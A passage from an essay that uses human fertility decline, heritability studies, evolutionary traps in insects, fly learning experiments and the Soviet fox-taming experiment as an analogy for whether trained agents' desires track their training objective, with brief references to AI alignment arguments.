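The simplest explanation is mismatch. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), this "adaptive lag" hypothesis holds that natural selection gave people a desire for sex but never shaped their minds to choose the best family size, and that modern contraception then separated sex from reproduction. Pérusse's and Kanazawa's results fit this well, but the first decline in fertility was well under way in many countries before modern contraceptives existed. Contraception made it easier to have a small family, and probably helped to push fertility below two.

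Kaplan's explanation starts from parental investment. In a foraging society, nearly all wealth is food, which ends up in people's bodies. A well-fed mother who breastfeeds for a shorter time conceives again sooner, so a better food supply leads to more births without planning. Parents also watch how much their children gain from being taught and fed, and adjust how much they invest in each child. Kaplan's team argue that these responses together once produced close to the best number of children.

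Money breaks the connection, because a higher salary does not make a woman ovulate more often once she has enough to eat. Meanwhile wages come to depend on education, so parents go on seeing returns from further years of school long after a forager's child would have learned all there was to learn. In Kaplan and colleagues' model, the number of children a couple can have is their income divided by what they spend on each child:

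n = I / c

If income doubles but the amount each child seems to need triples, the number of children falls by a third. Lower child mortality adds to the effect, since more children live long enough to need the full investment. The theory predicts that small families will produce better-educated children but no more descendants, as the studies in New Mexico and Sweden found.

This theory doesn't easily explain why rich couples, who could pay for several university educations, don't have much larger families than poor ones. Status competition may be the reason. If parents care about how their children compare with other people's, the amount that seems necessary to spend on each child rises with everyone's income, without limit. Lawson and Mace (2010) asked British mothers about the economic costs of raising children. Poorer and less educated mothers reported the greatest cost from having a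 second child, but wealthier and better-educated mothers reported the greatest cost from each child after that. A welfare state covers basic schooling however many siblings a child has, but parents have to divide their money for private tuition and house deposits among their children. In Sweden, too, growing up in a small family helped most where the parents already had high status.

*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that, within developing countries, the best evidence that siblings compete for their parents' resources comes from the more urban and economically developed places. If poverty were the main reason for having few children, one would expect the opposite.

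The remaining explanation is cultural. People learn from others how many children are normal and when to have them. Villagers get much of their advice from relatives, who have a genetic interest in more births, while city dwellers get it largely from colleagues, teachers and friends, who have no such interest. People also imitate the successful, many of whom succeeded partly by postponing children. The anthropologist Paul Turke made the related suggestion in 1989 that people who live far from their kin have fewer children because they see nobody nearby to help.

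Some evidence favours the cultural account. In the 1980s the Princeton European Fertility Project found that fertility often began to fall at about the same time in neighbouring provinces that shared a language, even when their economies differed. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the spread across Brazil of the television network Globo, which reached different areas at different times and whose popular soap operas showed small families. Women in areas that received Globo had fewer children than women in areas without it, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. This result is hard to explain by the returns to schooling or the supply of contraceptives.

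These explanations are compatible. A change in the returns to education may have started the decline among people who stood to gain from it, and imitation may have spread it to people who did not. The first three explanations all count as mismatch in a broad sense. In the cultural account, the desire itself changes, so a woman who would have wanted five children in 1850 wants two in 2020. The claim that human desires have hardly changed since Homer is right about the wish for children, but less clearly right about the number people want.

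### Limiting births among foragers and heirs

Some critics of the argument deny that human desires have departed from what was selected for. They point out that people have always limited their families, at least by infanticide and neglect, and that infants die unless somebody actively wants to keep them alive. The anthropologist David Lancy gives examples in *The Anthropology of Childhood*. Ache foragers in Paraguay disposed of roughly a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

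On this view, selection gave people many desires, including the wish for children, and a flexible way of weighing them against each other. Farmers want large families because children can soon work in the fields, while foragers want smaller ones because each child has to be carried and fed for years. In a modern city, children are expensive and unproductive, so people's preferences become similar to those of foragers. Their way of weighing desires is therefore working as it always did, even though the result looks like a failure.

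This is a serious objection to the view that our ancestors had sex without trying to control how many children they had. It includes two claims that we can check. One is that foragers have smaller families than farmers. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) cite an earlier survey that found no significant difference in fertility among foragers, gardeners and farmers. But a later comparison of closely related cultures, which Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) describe, found that women had about 0.2 more births for every additional 10% of their society's dependence on agriculture. If that relationship held across the whole range, women in a society that lived entirely by farming would have about two more births than women in one that lived entirely by foraging.

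That supports the critics on the direction of the effect, but the effect is too small to explain modern family sizes. Across 70 populations in which couples do not stop at a chosen number of children, women average 6.1 births. Subtracting two still leaves about four, compared with 1.4 in Sweden.

The other claim is that the old system is doing what it always did. Among foragers, this probably didn't harm fitness. A !Kung mother in the Kalahari who has a second baby too soon must carry two small children while she gathers food. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, reports that !Kung mothers carry their children for longer where there are more predators, which delays the next conception. In 1986 the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones compared !Kung birth intervals with the number of children who survived. When births came closer together, more of the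 children died, and intervals of around four years produced about as many survivors as any other spacing. Similar tests in other traditional societies have given mixed results. But a woman who spaces her births this way, or even abandons a newborn she can't carry, may lose little or no fitness.

A Swedish couple who stop at two children will probably have fewer grandchildren as a result, since a third child would almost certainly have survived and had as many children as each of the first two. The evidence about foragers shows that restraint is ancient, but in Sweden it no longer has the effect it once had.

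The comparison should also account for infant deaths. Foraging populations grew extremely slowly over the long run, so the average couple raised only slightly more than two children to adulthood. Modern couples raise about the same number or somewhat fewer. The biggest change is in how many they could raise, because medicine and cheap food have removed the deaths that once kept families small. Most of the shortfall comes from people not having additional children that they could raise but their ancestors could not.

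People began to accept fewer descendants long before modern contraception, once families had property to hand down. Kaplan and Lancaster cite suggestive evidence that some male herders marry fewer wives than they can afford, so that each child inherits more animals. Well-off families in the ancient Mediterranean sometimes abandoned infants to limit the number of heirs, leaving secret tokens so they could reclaim the child if an older sibling died. The Portuguese nobility of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries increasingly left their estates to the eldest son and sent younger children into the Church. If these families left fewer descendants than they might have, as Kaplan and Lancaster suspect, the departure from fitness began with heritable wealth some thousands of years ago. Yudkowsky's picture of a single fast burst of technology would then be too simple, but his argument would gain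 a second example of an environment that changed faster than selection could respond.

### How many children people want

Critics also argue that people want children for their own sake, and that this desire is much closer to what selection favours than the desire for sex is. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a post on an AI forum, observes that couples who could have protected sex for the rest of their lives often choose to stop using condoms. Others go through IVF, which is very uncomfortable and expensive and involves no sexual pleasure. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of adults neither had children nor wanted any.

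In the simplest form of the argument, selection gave people a desire for sex but not for children. If that were true, reliable contraception should have reduced births almost to zero, and it didn't. That leaves the question of whether people who had all the children they wanted would have as many descendants as they could.

Many people have fewer children than they want. Eva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) compared the number of children that young women in 19 European countries and the United States intended to have in the 1990s with the number that women born in the same years had by about age 40. In every country, the women had fewer children on average than they had intended, and more of them were childless than had intended to be. The gap was widest among the highly educated in most countries. Kaplan's team had predicted this in 2002, because long training and a careful search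 for a partner delay the first birth until fertility has begun to decline.

Contraception prevents couples from having more children than they want, but it cannot help those who have fewer. Suppose ten couples all want two children. Seven couples have two, two couples have one, and one couple has none, for an average of 1.6. Before reliable contraception, a few of the seven would have had a third or fourth child by accident, and the average might have been two or more. Fertility can therefore be below replacement even when everybody wants enough children to replace themselves.

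So part of the shortfall is involuntary and is not evidence that the wish for children is a poor guide to fitness. But it is the smaller part. In the example, giving all ten couples the number of children they want raises the average from 1.6 to 2. The Swedish results imply that the number that would maximise fitness is well above 2, and few people in rich countries want five or six children. A wish for about two children is a proxy like the others. It served fitness when most couples could hope to see only about two grow up, but the number wanted does not increase when a couple could easily support more. The forum post suggests that human rewards may have a cap, so that sixteen children would feel no better than three.

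Defenders of the argument also use thought experiments to separate human desires, including love of children, from a desire for fitness. Suppose someone offered to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that led them to safe and fertile places more reliably, while keeping them just as attractive to partners. Most people would refuse, but a creature that cared only about fitness would accept. Many parents would also see little loss if their children could live on happily without any DNA, although this would end their genetic line. These examples settle the representation test, which hardly anyone disputes, but they can't show how many descendants people forgo.

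### Why so few men donate sperm

A commenter on the same forum post argued that condoms are a weak example and that sperm donation is a much better one. The commenter claimed that a man could father hundreds of children through clinics or private arrangements for roughly the price of a monthly travel pass. Most men have one or two children, so almost all forgo an increase of more than 10,000%. By comparison, the gene variants that let adults digest milk, among the most strongly favoured in recent human evolution, gave their carriers an advantage of about 5%.

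The figure is too high for men who donate sperm through official channels. British rules allow clinics to use one donor's sperm for no more than ten families, so a donor might have ten to twenty children that way. Other countries also set limits, and clinics turn away a large share of the men who apply. Some men go far beyond the limits. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer, who had fathered at least 550 children, to stop donating to new parents. His case confirms that a man can have hundreds of children, and the worldwide news coverage shows that men rarely try to.

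Donating sperm takes a few afternoons, and even ten extra children would be an enormous gain in fitness. Yet British clinics have often reported a shortage of donors, which would not happen if men really aimed to spread their genes. The shortage is therefore strong evidence that most men do not have that aim. Most feel no desire to donate because nothing like sperm donation existed while their desires were evolving.

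Sperm donation is a much poorer guide to how many descendants people in general could have had. The demographers' *Policy and Research Paper N°12* points out that only a tiny share of men can have more children through insemination, because the rest can have no more than their partners conceive and carry. If a million men volunteered and 10,000 women wanted a donor's child, the average gain would be a hundredth of a child per man. Every child has one father and one mother, so men as a group can have more children only if women bear more. The fitness that people in general give up therefore depends on how many more children couples could raise. The best evidence on that is the straight line in the Swedish data.

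## Genetic evidence on whether selection is closing the gap

People in rich countries have fewer children than they could raise, and some have far fewer than others. If genes account for part of that difference, selection is already acting on it, because people from large families make up more of the next generation and tend to resemble their parents. In a stable environment, selection might eventually close much of the gap between what people want and what leaves the most descendants, as continued training might correct an AI system.

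### Twins before and after birth control

Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Suppose the correlation in number of children is 0.35 between identical twins and 0.20 between fraternal twins. The simplest estimate is then

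h² = 2 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.30

A shared home should raise the correlations for identical and fraternal twins equally, so its effect should cancel out. It won't cancel completely if identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do.

Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, studied Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 and between 1953 and 1964. They found that the genetic influence on fertility depended on sex and on social conditions. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that heritability among the women in this study was close to zero before birth rates fell, reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall, and remained strong in the later group.

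One would expect this pattern if the wish for children had been largely redundant until couples could choose how many to have. But other inherited traits, such as the conscientiousness to use contraception reliably, could produce the same rise. Collins and Page also cite an American study in which the heritability of people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size ranged from 0.24 to 0.76. If these estimates are right, variants that affect the wish for children already exist, and selection can act on them without new mutations.

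Estimates of how strongly genes influence the number of children people have vary a good deal. In *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001) studied Danish twins born from 1953 to 1959 and attributed slightly more than a quarter of the variation to genes. They found a stronger genetic influence on the age at which people first tried to conceive. The preferred estimate in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, a 2026 review, is about 15%, from a study of birth intervals that carefully controlled for outside influences.

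Family resemblance alone cannot show whether a trait comes from genes or upbringing. In 1930 Fisher reported that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had. Genetic inheritance would explain why the second figure is about half the first, since a mother passes on half her genes and a grandmother a quarter. On that explanation, doubling 0.21 gives a heritability of about 0.4. But a family custom that weakened by half in each generation would produce the same figures.

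### Earlier births on Île aux Coudres

The best evidence that selection has recently changed human reproduction comes from Île aux Coudres, a small island in the St. Lawrence River near Québec City. Thirty families settled there between 1720 and 1773, and the church recorded their descendants' births, marriages and deaths. Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection*, studied women who married on the island between 1800 and 1939. Over those 140 years, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22.

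The islanders did not practise birth control, so women who had their first child earlier generally had more children. Other things being equal, a woman who had her first child one standard deviation (4.3 years) later than average raised about 1.7 fewer children to the age of 15, compared with an average of 5.1.

Better food could also have led women to have children earlier. To separate genetic change from other causes, Milot and colleagues used the records of all of each woman's relatives to estimate her breeding value, the part of her age at first birth due to inherited genes. They then simulated genes passing down the same family tree at random to see how large a trend would arise by chance alone.

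| | All 572 women | 363 women, without families that had unusually long gaps between births |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of age at first birth (95% interval) | 0.55 (0.30 to 0.90) | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.73) |
| Estimated genetic change | −2.95 years | −1.74 years |
| Probability of so large a trend by chance | 0.9% | 5.8% |

On these estimates, genes account for two fifths to three quarters of the four-year fall. Growing up in the same family had almost no separate effect, and child survival was no better at the end of the period than at the start, which counts against improved nutrition as the main cause. In a follow-up, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues (2017) found that age at first birth explained 15.9% of the variation in individuals' contributions to the island's population growth over 108 years. They attributed 6.1 percentage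 points of this to genes.

The island was unusually favourable to such a change. Its families had similar work, land and religion, and little stopped a woman from marrying young. Selection for early births was also strong in pre-industrial Finland, yet *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* reports that couples kept having their first child in their mid- to late twenties for 350 years, up to 12 generations. The study suggests, speculatively, that couples had to save enough to marry, and that this outweighed any genetic tendency to have children sooner.

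### Searching the genome

Researchers can also look for the variants themselves. A genome-wide association study tests millions of places in the genome, one at a time, to see whether people with more copies of a variant differ in some trait. A polygenic score adds up the results for one person:

score = Σ βⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and βⱼ is the variant's estimated effect. If people with higher scores for a trait have more children, the Price equation implies that the average score will rise in the next generation.

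*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (Mathieson and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or with childlessness. Many of these regions are involved in reproductive biology, including the timing of puberty and menopause, sex hormones and endometriosis. Variants in one gene, *ARHGAP27*, were associated with having more children but a shorter reproductive lifespan.

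The effects of individual variants are tiny. In a sample of that size, a variant can meet the usual standard of evidence even if it explains only about 0.004% of the variation in number of children. If the variant has a frequency of 50% and the number of children has a standard deviation of 1.2, that is about a hundredth of a child per copy. With an average of two children, this is an advantage of 0.5%, and the variant would take about 80 generations, more than 2,000 years, to go from 50% to 60%. A trait that depends on thousands of variants can change much faster, because small shifts in all of them add up.

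Such small effects are easy to confuse with the effects of differences in background. If a variant with no effect on family size happens to be common in a religious region where families are large, a study of the whole country may still link it to having more children. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains that this problem is worst for traits tied to education and social position, such as family size. Comparing siblings largely avoids it, because siblings inherit a parent's variants at random. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, a 2024 review, adds that association studies mostly detect common variants and miss rare ones that selection is strongly removing.

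Genetic data also don't settle whether selection is acting on desires. According to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, people with higher polygenic scores for number of children tend to have fewer years of education. The scores may therefore partly reflect a tendency to leave school and start a family early, without any stronger wish for children. The links to reproductive biology that Mathieson's team found are even weaker evidence of a change in what people want.

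### What the breeder's equation predicts

Animal breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation. R is the change in the average from that generation to the next. When the trait is the number of children itself, S is the variance in that number divided by its mean, as in the simple form of Fisher's theorem.

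Collins and Page used this equation to challenge the United Nations' population forecasts. For countries where the decline in fertility was complete, the UN model assumed that the rate f would fluctuate around a long-term average μ:

f(next) = μ + ρ(f − μ) + random error

Collins and Page replaced this with a rate that rises as people from larger families make up more of the population. They assumed a Poisson distribution of family sizes, in which the variance equals the mean, so the selection differential (S) is always 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility in their model rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation.

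Their median projection for the world in 2095–2100 was 2.21 births per woman, compared with 1.82 under the UN's assumption. For Europe it was 2.46 instead of 1.83. They projected a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance that it would stabilise this century. The economist Robin Hanson, in his essay *How Long Will Population Fall?*, puts the start of the rise in this projection at about 2060.

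The prediction depends heavily on the two numbers that go into it. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* gives an average family size of 2.15 in the 1970s, with a standard deviation of 1.11. That makes S equal to 1.11² / 2.15, or 0.57. (If the Finnish figures leave out women without children, the true value is higher.) For a country with Sweden's current rate of 1.4, the time needed to reach 2.1 is then:

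| Heritability | Selection differential | Rise per generation | Years to go from 1.4 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 70 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 140 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.17 | about 120 |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.09 | about 240 |

Reaching 2.1 would stop the population from shrinking, but it would not close the gap on the attainment test. In the Swedish registers, people with the largest families had the most descendants. If five children were the best number, reaching it would take 360 years even at the fastest rate in the table. All these figures depend on heritability, variation and the environment staying the same, and according to the Finnish study of reproductive timing, projections beyond one generation are highly unreliable.

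### Why a rebound may not come

In Collins and Page's equation, fertility in countries past the transition can fall only through random fluctuations. But Sweden's rate dropped from nearly 2.0 in 2010 to about 1.4 in 2024. The world's rate was 2.52 when their projection began. The UN's estimate for 2024 was 2.25, already close to the level Collins and Page expected at the end of the century.

Critics of the rebound also point out that it requires children from large families to have large families themselves. Suppose women in a group have 1.3 daughters each, but only 70% of those daughters go on to have large families. Each generation is then 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 times the size of the last, so the group shrinks unless outsiders join, even though mothers' and daughters' family sizes would still be correlated. High-fertility groups can also start having fewer children. Between American women born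 in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, completed family size fell by about a fifth among both the religious and the non-religious.

Collins and Page discuss a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) that combines inherited preferences with lifestyles people copy from others. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among people it suits. People who still prefer large families then make up more of each generation, and fertility recovers. But if new lifestyles keep appearing, each may attract some of the people who resisted the last one, and fertility can stay low.

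Collins and Page accept that something new could lower fertility again, such as a virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people spend time together. But they argue that another fall would need a new kind of cause, because couples in rich countries already control their fertility almost completely and few children die. Parents who still have large families have, in effect, shown that they can resist the known causes. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some recovery if the environment is stable, but it gives no reason to think it will be.

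Recent forecasts tend to support the critics. Fertility fell below 1.3 births per woman in several European countries in the 1990s, then recovered somewhat in most of them over the following decade. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) predicts only a modest rise in the countries where fertility is lowest, and more countries with very low fertility by 2038. The paper adds that even this modest rise may be optimistic, because few past recoveries have lasted. Selection can continue even if fertility stays low, because it depends only on relative fitness.

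### The speed of selection and the speed of change

Finland's average family size fell from 5.38 in the 1870s to 3.50 in the 1900s, a drop of 1.88 children in roughly one generation. At the rates in the table above, reversing that drop through selection would take between six and 22 generations. Selection was probably stronger during the fall, because family sizes varied so much. The Finnish figures for the 1900s give a selection differential (S) of about 1.9. With the highest Danish heritability, 0.5, the response would be just under one child per generation, about half the speed of the fall.

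Age at first birth shows a similar difference. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that women who started one standard deviation later than average had fewer children. The shortfall was 30% of the average for women with only primary education and 14% for those with a university education. Milot's team cite an average heritability of 0.11 for age at first birth in contemporary populations. If the standard deviation is about five years, the breeder's equation predicts that first births will come only one to two months earlier each generation. But women in many countries have postponed their first child by about five years since 1970. On Île aux Coudres, where conditions were much more favourable to genetic change, the larger estimate of that change is about one year over fifty years.

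Milot and colleagues warn against relying on the breeder's equation outside controlled breeding, because a trait may be correlated with larger families without causing them. For example, education could both delay births and reduce the number of children people want. This kind of error usually makes the predicted response too large, so selection would be even slower than predicted.

These comparisons support Yudkowsky's claim that technology changed human life too fast for selection to respond, even if the change did not come in a single burst. They also show that the gap could be temporary. If conditions stayed the same, people a few centuries from now might well want more children than people do today. But changes in the environment have been widening the gap faster than selection can close it, and each new change may alter which variants lead to more children. Collins and Page cite evidence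 that the relevant genes already differ between countries.

Even if birth rates recovered completely, people would still not have fitness as a goal. Selection would favour whatever traits led to more births under the conditions of the time, such as a stronger love of babies, less interest in a long education or carelessness with contraception. Each would be another proxy for fitness. Carelessness, for instance, would stop leading to more births once contraception no longer required care.

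## Animals misled by new environments, and animals bred on purpose

People created most of the conditions that now separate their desires from fitness, such as inherited property and the contraceptive pill. Studies of insects and birds can test whether such a separation happens only in a clever species with a culture. With animals, unlike with people, experimenters can also choose the selection criterion and follow the results for dozens of generations.

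### Supernormal stimuli

A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen held model gull heads in front of young chicks and counted the pecks. As Hailman notes in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed in 1950 that an extremely long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one. Chicks also pecked faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a realistic model, though the rod doesn't look much like a gull. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it triggers an inborn response more strongly than the natural object does. Tinbergen also described an oystercatcher, a kind of wading bird, that tried to sit on a giant model egg rather than its own.

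The oystercatcher could be following the rule "sit on the biggest egg" or the rule "sit on the egg closest to the usual size". In a natural nest, where the eggs differ by a few millimetres, both rules lead to about the same number of chicks, so neither spreads at the other's expense. The difference matters only when somebody puts a huge egg in the nest. Similarly, the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' maze could be following either of two rules, and the difference doesn't matter until it meets a blue door.

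A supernormal stimulus does not by itself reduce fitness. Gull chicks lose nothing by preferring striped rods, because there are none on the beach, and they quickly adjust what they peck at as they gain experience. The experiments show only that an inborn preference can keep getting stronger as a stimulus goes beyond the range the animal's ancestors met. The human appetite for ice cream may be similar.

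Tinbergen's results on colour are less tidy than textbooks suggest. According to an account reposted in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, his original data overstated the chicks' liking for colours other than red. He ran a second experiment with red and black spots, found that the chicks preferred red, and used the result to correct the first figures. He no longer mentioned the correction in his books of 1951 and 1953. Carel ten Cate, who repeated the colour experiments with colleagues in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), thinks a series of small changes made the finding look simpler than it was. This problem concerns the findings on the colour of the spot, not those on the long, thin bill.

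### Evolutionary traps

Animals rely on cues that were linked to good results in the past. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) gives a general account of what happens when a sudden change in the environment breaks that link. In the most severe traps, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness.

The best-known example is an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for females, which are large and flightless. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males at Dongara, Western Australia, trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. They then laid four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013)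 quotes their report that two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and that six males mounted the bottles in total. None left until the researchers removed them. One male they found held on to his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that male beetles were attracted by the colour of the glass and by small bumps that reflected light much as the pits on a beetle's body do. They inferred this from the resemblance, based on a handful of bottles.

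Mayflies make a similar mistake when they lay their eggs. They find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, meaning light whose waves vibrate mostly horizontally. Dry asphalt reflects such light too, sometimes more strongly polarised than the light from a nearby stream. Females therefore lay eggs on roads, where the eggs dry out and die.

The mayflies' mistake probably harms their species more than the beetles' does, because nothing replaces the eggs laid on the road. A male beetle that spends his day on a bottle may father nothing, but other males can mate with the females he missed, so the next generation may be almost as large. A trap can therefore cause the individuals in it a serious loss on the attainment test but have little effect on the lineage test.

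Both insects can be misled without culture or planning, so a proxy can fail in a new environment without human intelligence. For the same reason, the insects are weaker evidence about planners. A beetle may have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, only a response that a bottle happens to trigger, whereas people who use contraception foresee its effect and want it.

### Whether trapped populations adapt

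Biologists have recorded animals of many species preferring habitats that are bad for their fitness, according to *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change*. These records are a poor guide to how common such traps are, because researchers have little reason to write a paper about animals that aren't misled.

Schlaepfer's team warned that a trap can drive a population extinct if its numbers fall below a critical size before it has adapted. Suppose 10,000 insects live beside a new road and reproduce by copying themselves. One in a hundred carries a variant that makes it ignore asphalt, and carriers leave 1.2 offspring each. If the others leave 0.9 each, the population shrinks to about 3,500 by generation 14, then recovers as the carriers take over, and is back at 10,000 by generation 25. If the others leave none, the recovery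 takes about as long, but the population first drops to 120, when one bad summer could wipe it out. Without any carriers, neither population recovers unless a suitable mutation arises in time.

Twenty-five generations is 25 years for an insect that breeds once a year and over 600 years for people. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* calls the losses during those generations the demographic cost of selection.

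Models of real landscapes offer some hope for trapped populations. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) finds considerable scope for rapid evolution to save them, which would help explain why so many species survive in landscapes that people have drastically altered. In this model, extinction is more likely when people spoil a habitat that animals already use than when people add an attractive but harmful new one. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) finds that traps do most harm when they are very attractive, severely reduce fitness and make up much of the available habitat.

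How stable a trap is also depends on how animals acquire their preference. *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an experiment in which adaptation itself produced a trap, argues that a trap can be very stable if the preference is directly genetic. It should be less stable if animals prefer the kind of place where they were born, because a few will settle in the better habitat by mistake, their young will prefer it, and those young will leave more offspring than animals that stay in the trap.

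Individual animals can sometimes learn to avoid these mistakes too, but only if they survive making them. Many animals readily associate nausea with the taste of something they ate. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* attributes this bias to taste being a better guide to toxins than sights or sounds are. The bias can't help an Australian predator that dies from its first mouthful of cane toad, a poisonous species that people introduced.

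### Breeding flies that learn different lessons

Nobody watched selection give the jewel beetle its response to shiny brown surfaces. Biologists reconstruct such histories afterwards, so critics can always ask for proof. Explanations of prepared learning, animals' readiness to learn some things faster than others, such as monkeys' readiness to fear snakes, had the same problem. The biologist Aimee Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis that earlier explanations were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

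Fruit flies breed fast enough for a direct test. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, gave flies a choice of egg-laying surfaces, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical, and then removed the quinine. The experiment favoured flies that remembered which surface had been bitter and still avoided it hours later. After 51 generations, the selected populations had become better at learning and remembering.

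Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, asked whether selection could also determine which lessons flies learn. They offered flies egg-laying sites that differed in both colour and smell. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a bat researcher's essay, describes the experiment's four artificial worlds, each with ten fly populations. In one world, colour always showed where the quinine was, and smell was only half as reliable. In another, smell was the reliable cue. In the other two, the cues were equally good or equally bad. Eggs laid at the wrong site did not survive.

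After 40 generations, flies from the environment with reliable smells had become quicker to connect quinine with a smell and slower to connect it with a colour. Flies from the environment with reliable colours had changed in the opposite way.

David Stephens distinguishes this method from ordinary breeding in *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), a university press release. He and Dunlap set up an environment and let egg survival determine the next generation, rather than picking out flies that paid attention to smells. Selection was for surviving offspring, and the flies evolved a bias towards whichever cue had predicted where offspring would survive. This illustrates the second premise of the argument on a small scale, though for a disposition to learn rather than a desire. It also implies that a fly that evolved where smell was the useful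 cue would be at a disadvantage if colour became the only useful one, because it had lost some of its ability to learn about colour.

Experiments with bats show that a learning bias can badly mislead an animal in the wrong setting. A South American bat that feeds from flowers, which stay where they are, learns the location of food almost at once. When researchers put food behind one of two very different shapes and kept swapping their positions, the same species needed more than 5,000 trials to choose the right shape 85% of the time. By contrast, a Natterer's bat, which hunts insects, learned by shape. After finding mealworms by accident in a round bowl, it associated food with round bowls. When offered an empty round bowl and a square one holding about 250 live mealworms, it attacked the round one 20 times and the square one twice.

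Selection does not always produce a preference so readily. One experiment tried to breed flies that would lay more of their eggs on an aqua-coloured surface, but the flies did not change. Another, over 140 generations, produced populations with different biases between pineapple and orange flavours. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, recommend such experiments to economists who want to know where preferences come from. The experiments could also supply some of the measurements that the models of evolution as a designer lack.

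### The Russian farm foxes

Animal breeders, unlike Dunlap and Stephens, judge each animal's behaviour and decide which animals reproduce. Some writers on AI consider breeding a better model of training than natural selection is.

The most famous experiment of this kind began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Researchers put a hand into each fox's cage and bred the foxes that reacted with the least fear. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that about 5% of the males and 20% of the females bred in each generation. Researchers occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

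The foxes' behaviour had clearly changed within about ten generations. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, described in 1999 a class of foxes she called the "domesticated elite", which whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. This class made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% by the time she wrote.

The breeder's equation makes this speed less surprising. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females average 1.40. The selection differential is the average of the two, about 1.73 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, the equation predicts that average tameness rises by about half a standard deviation each generation, or about five over ten generations. The real change was probably smaller, because the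 new foxes diluted it and selection reduces variation. Still, selection on tameness was much stronger than selection on family size in Finland in the 1970s, which was only about half a standard deviation.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) shows that Belyaev's foxes descended from animals on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders opened the first fox farm in 1887, although popular accounts usually say he started with wild foxes. Most foxes would not breed in captivity, and females often ate their young. Lord's team found no record of farmers deliberately breeding for friendliness, but experts at the time noticed that docile foxes had more pups, so life on the farms may have favoured tameness without anyone intending it. Leo Frank, a farmer photographed in 1922 with a silver fox in his arms, supplied 65 pairs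 to the Soviet fur industry in 1928. Geneticists examined the maternal DNA of 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all 24 had Canadian ancestry in that line.

Belyaev also preferred to start with unusually calm foxes. Lord and her colleagues conclude that he selected among gene variants already present, as breeders of working dogs do. They cite a study in which dogs bred for nervousness changed within three generations. Belyaev also tried breeding wild river otters, but few reproduced successfully and he gave up.

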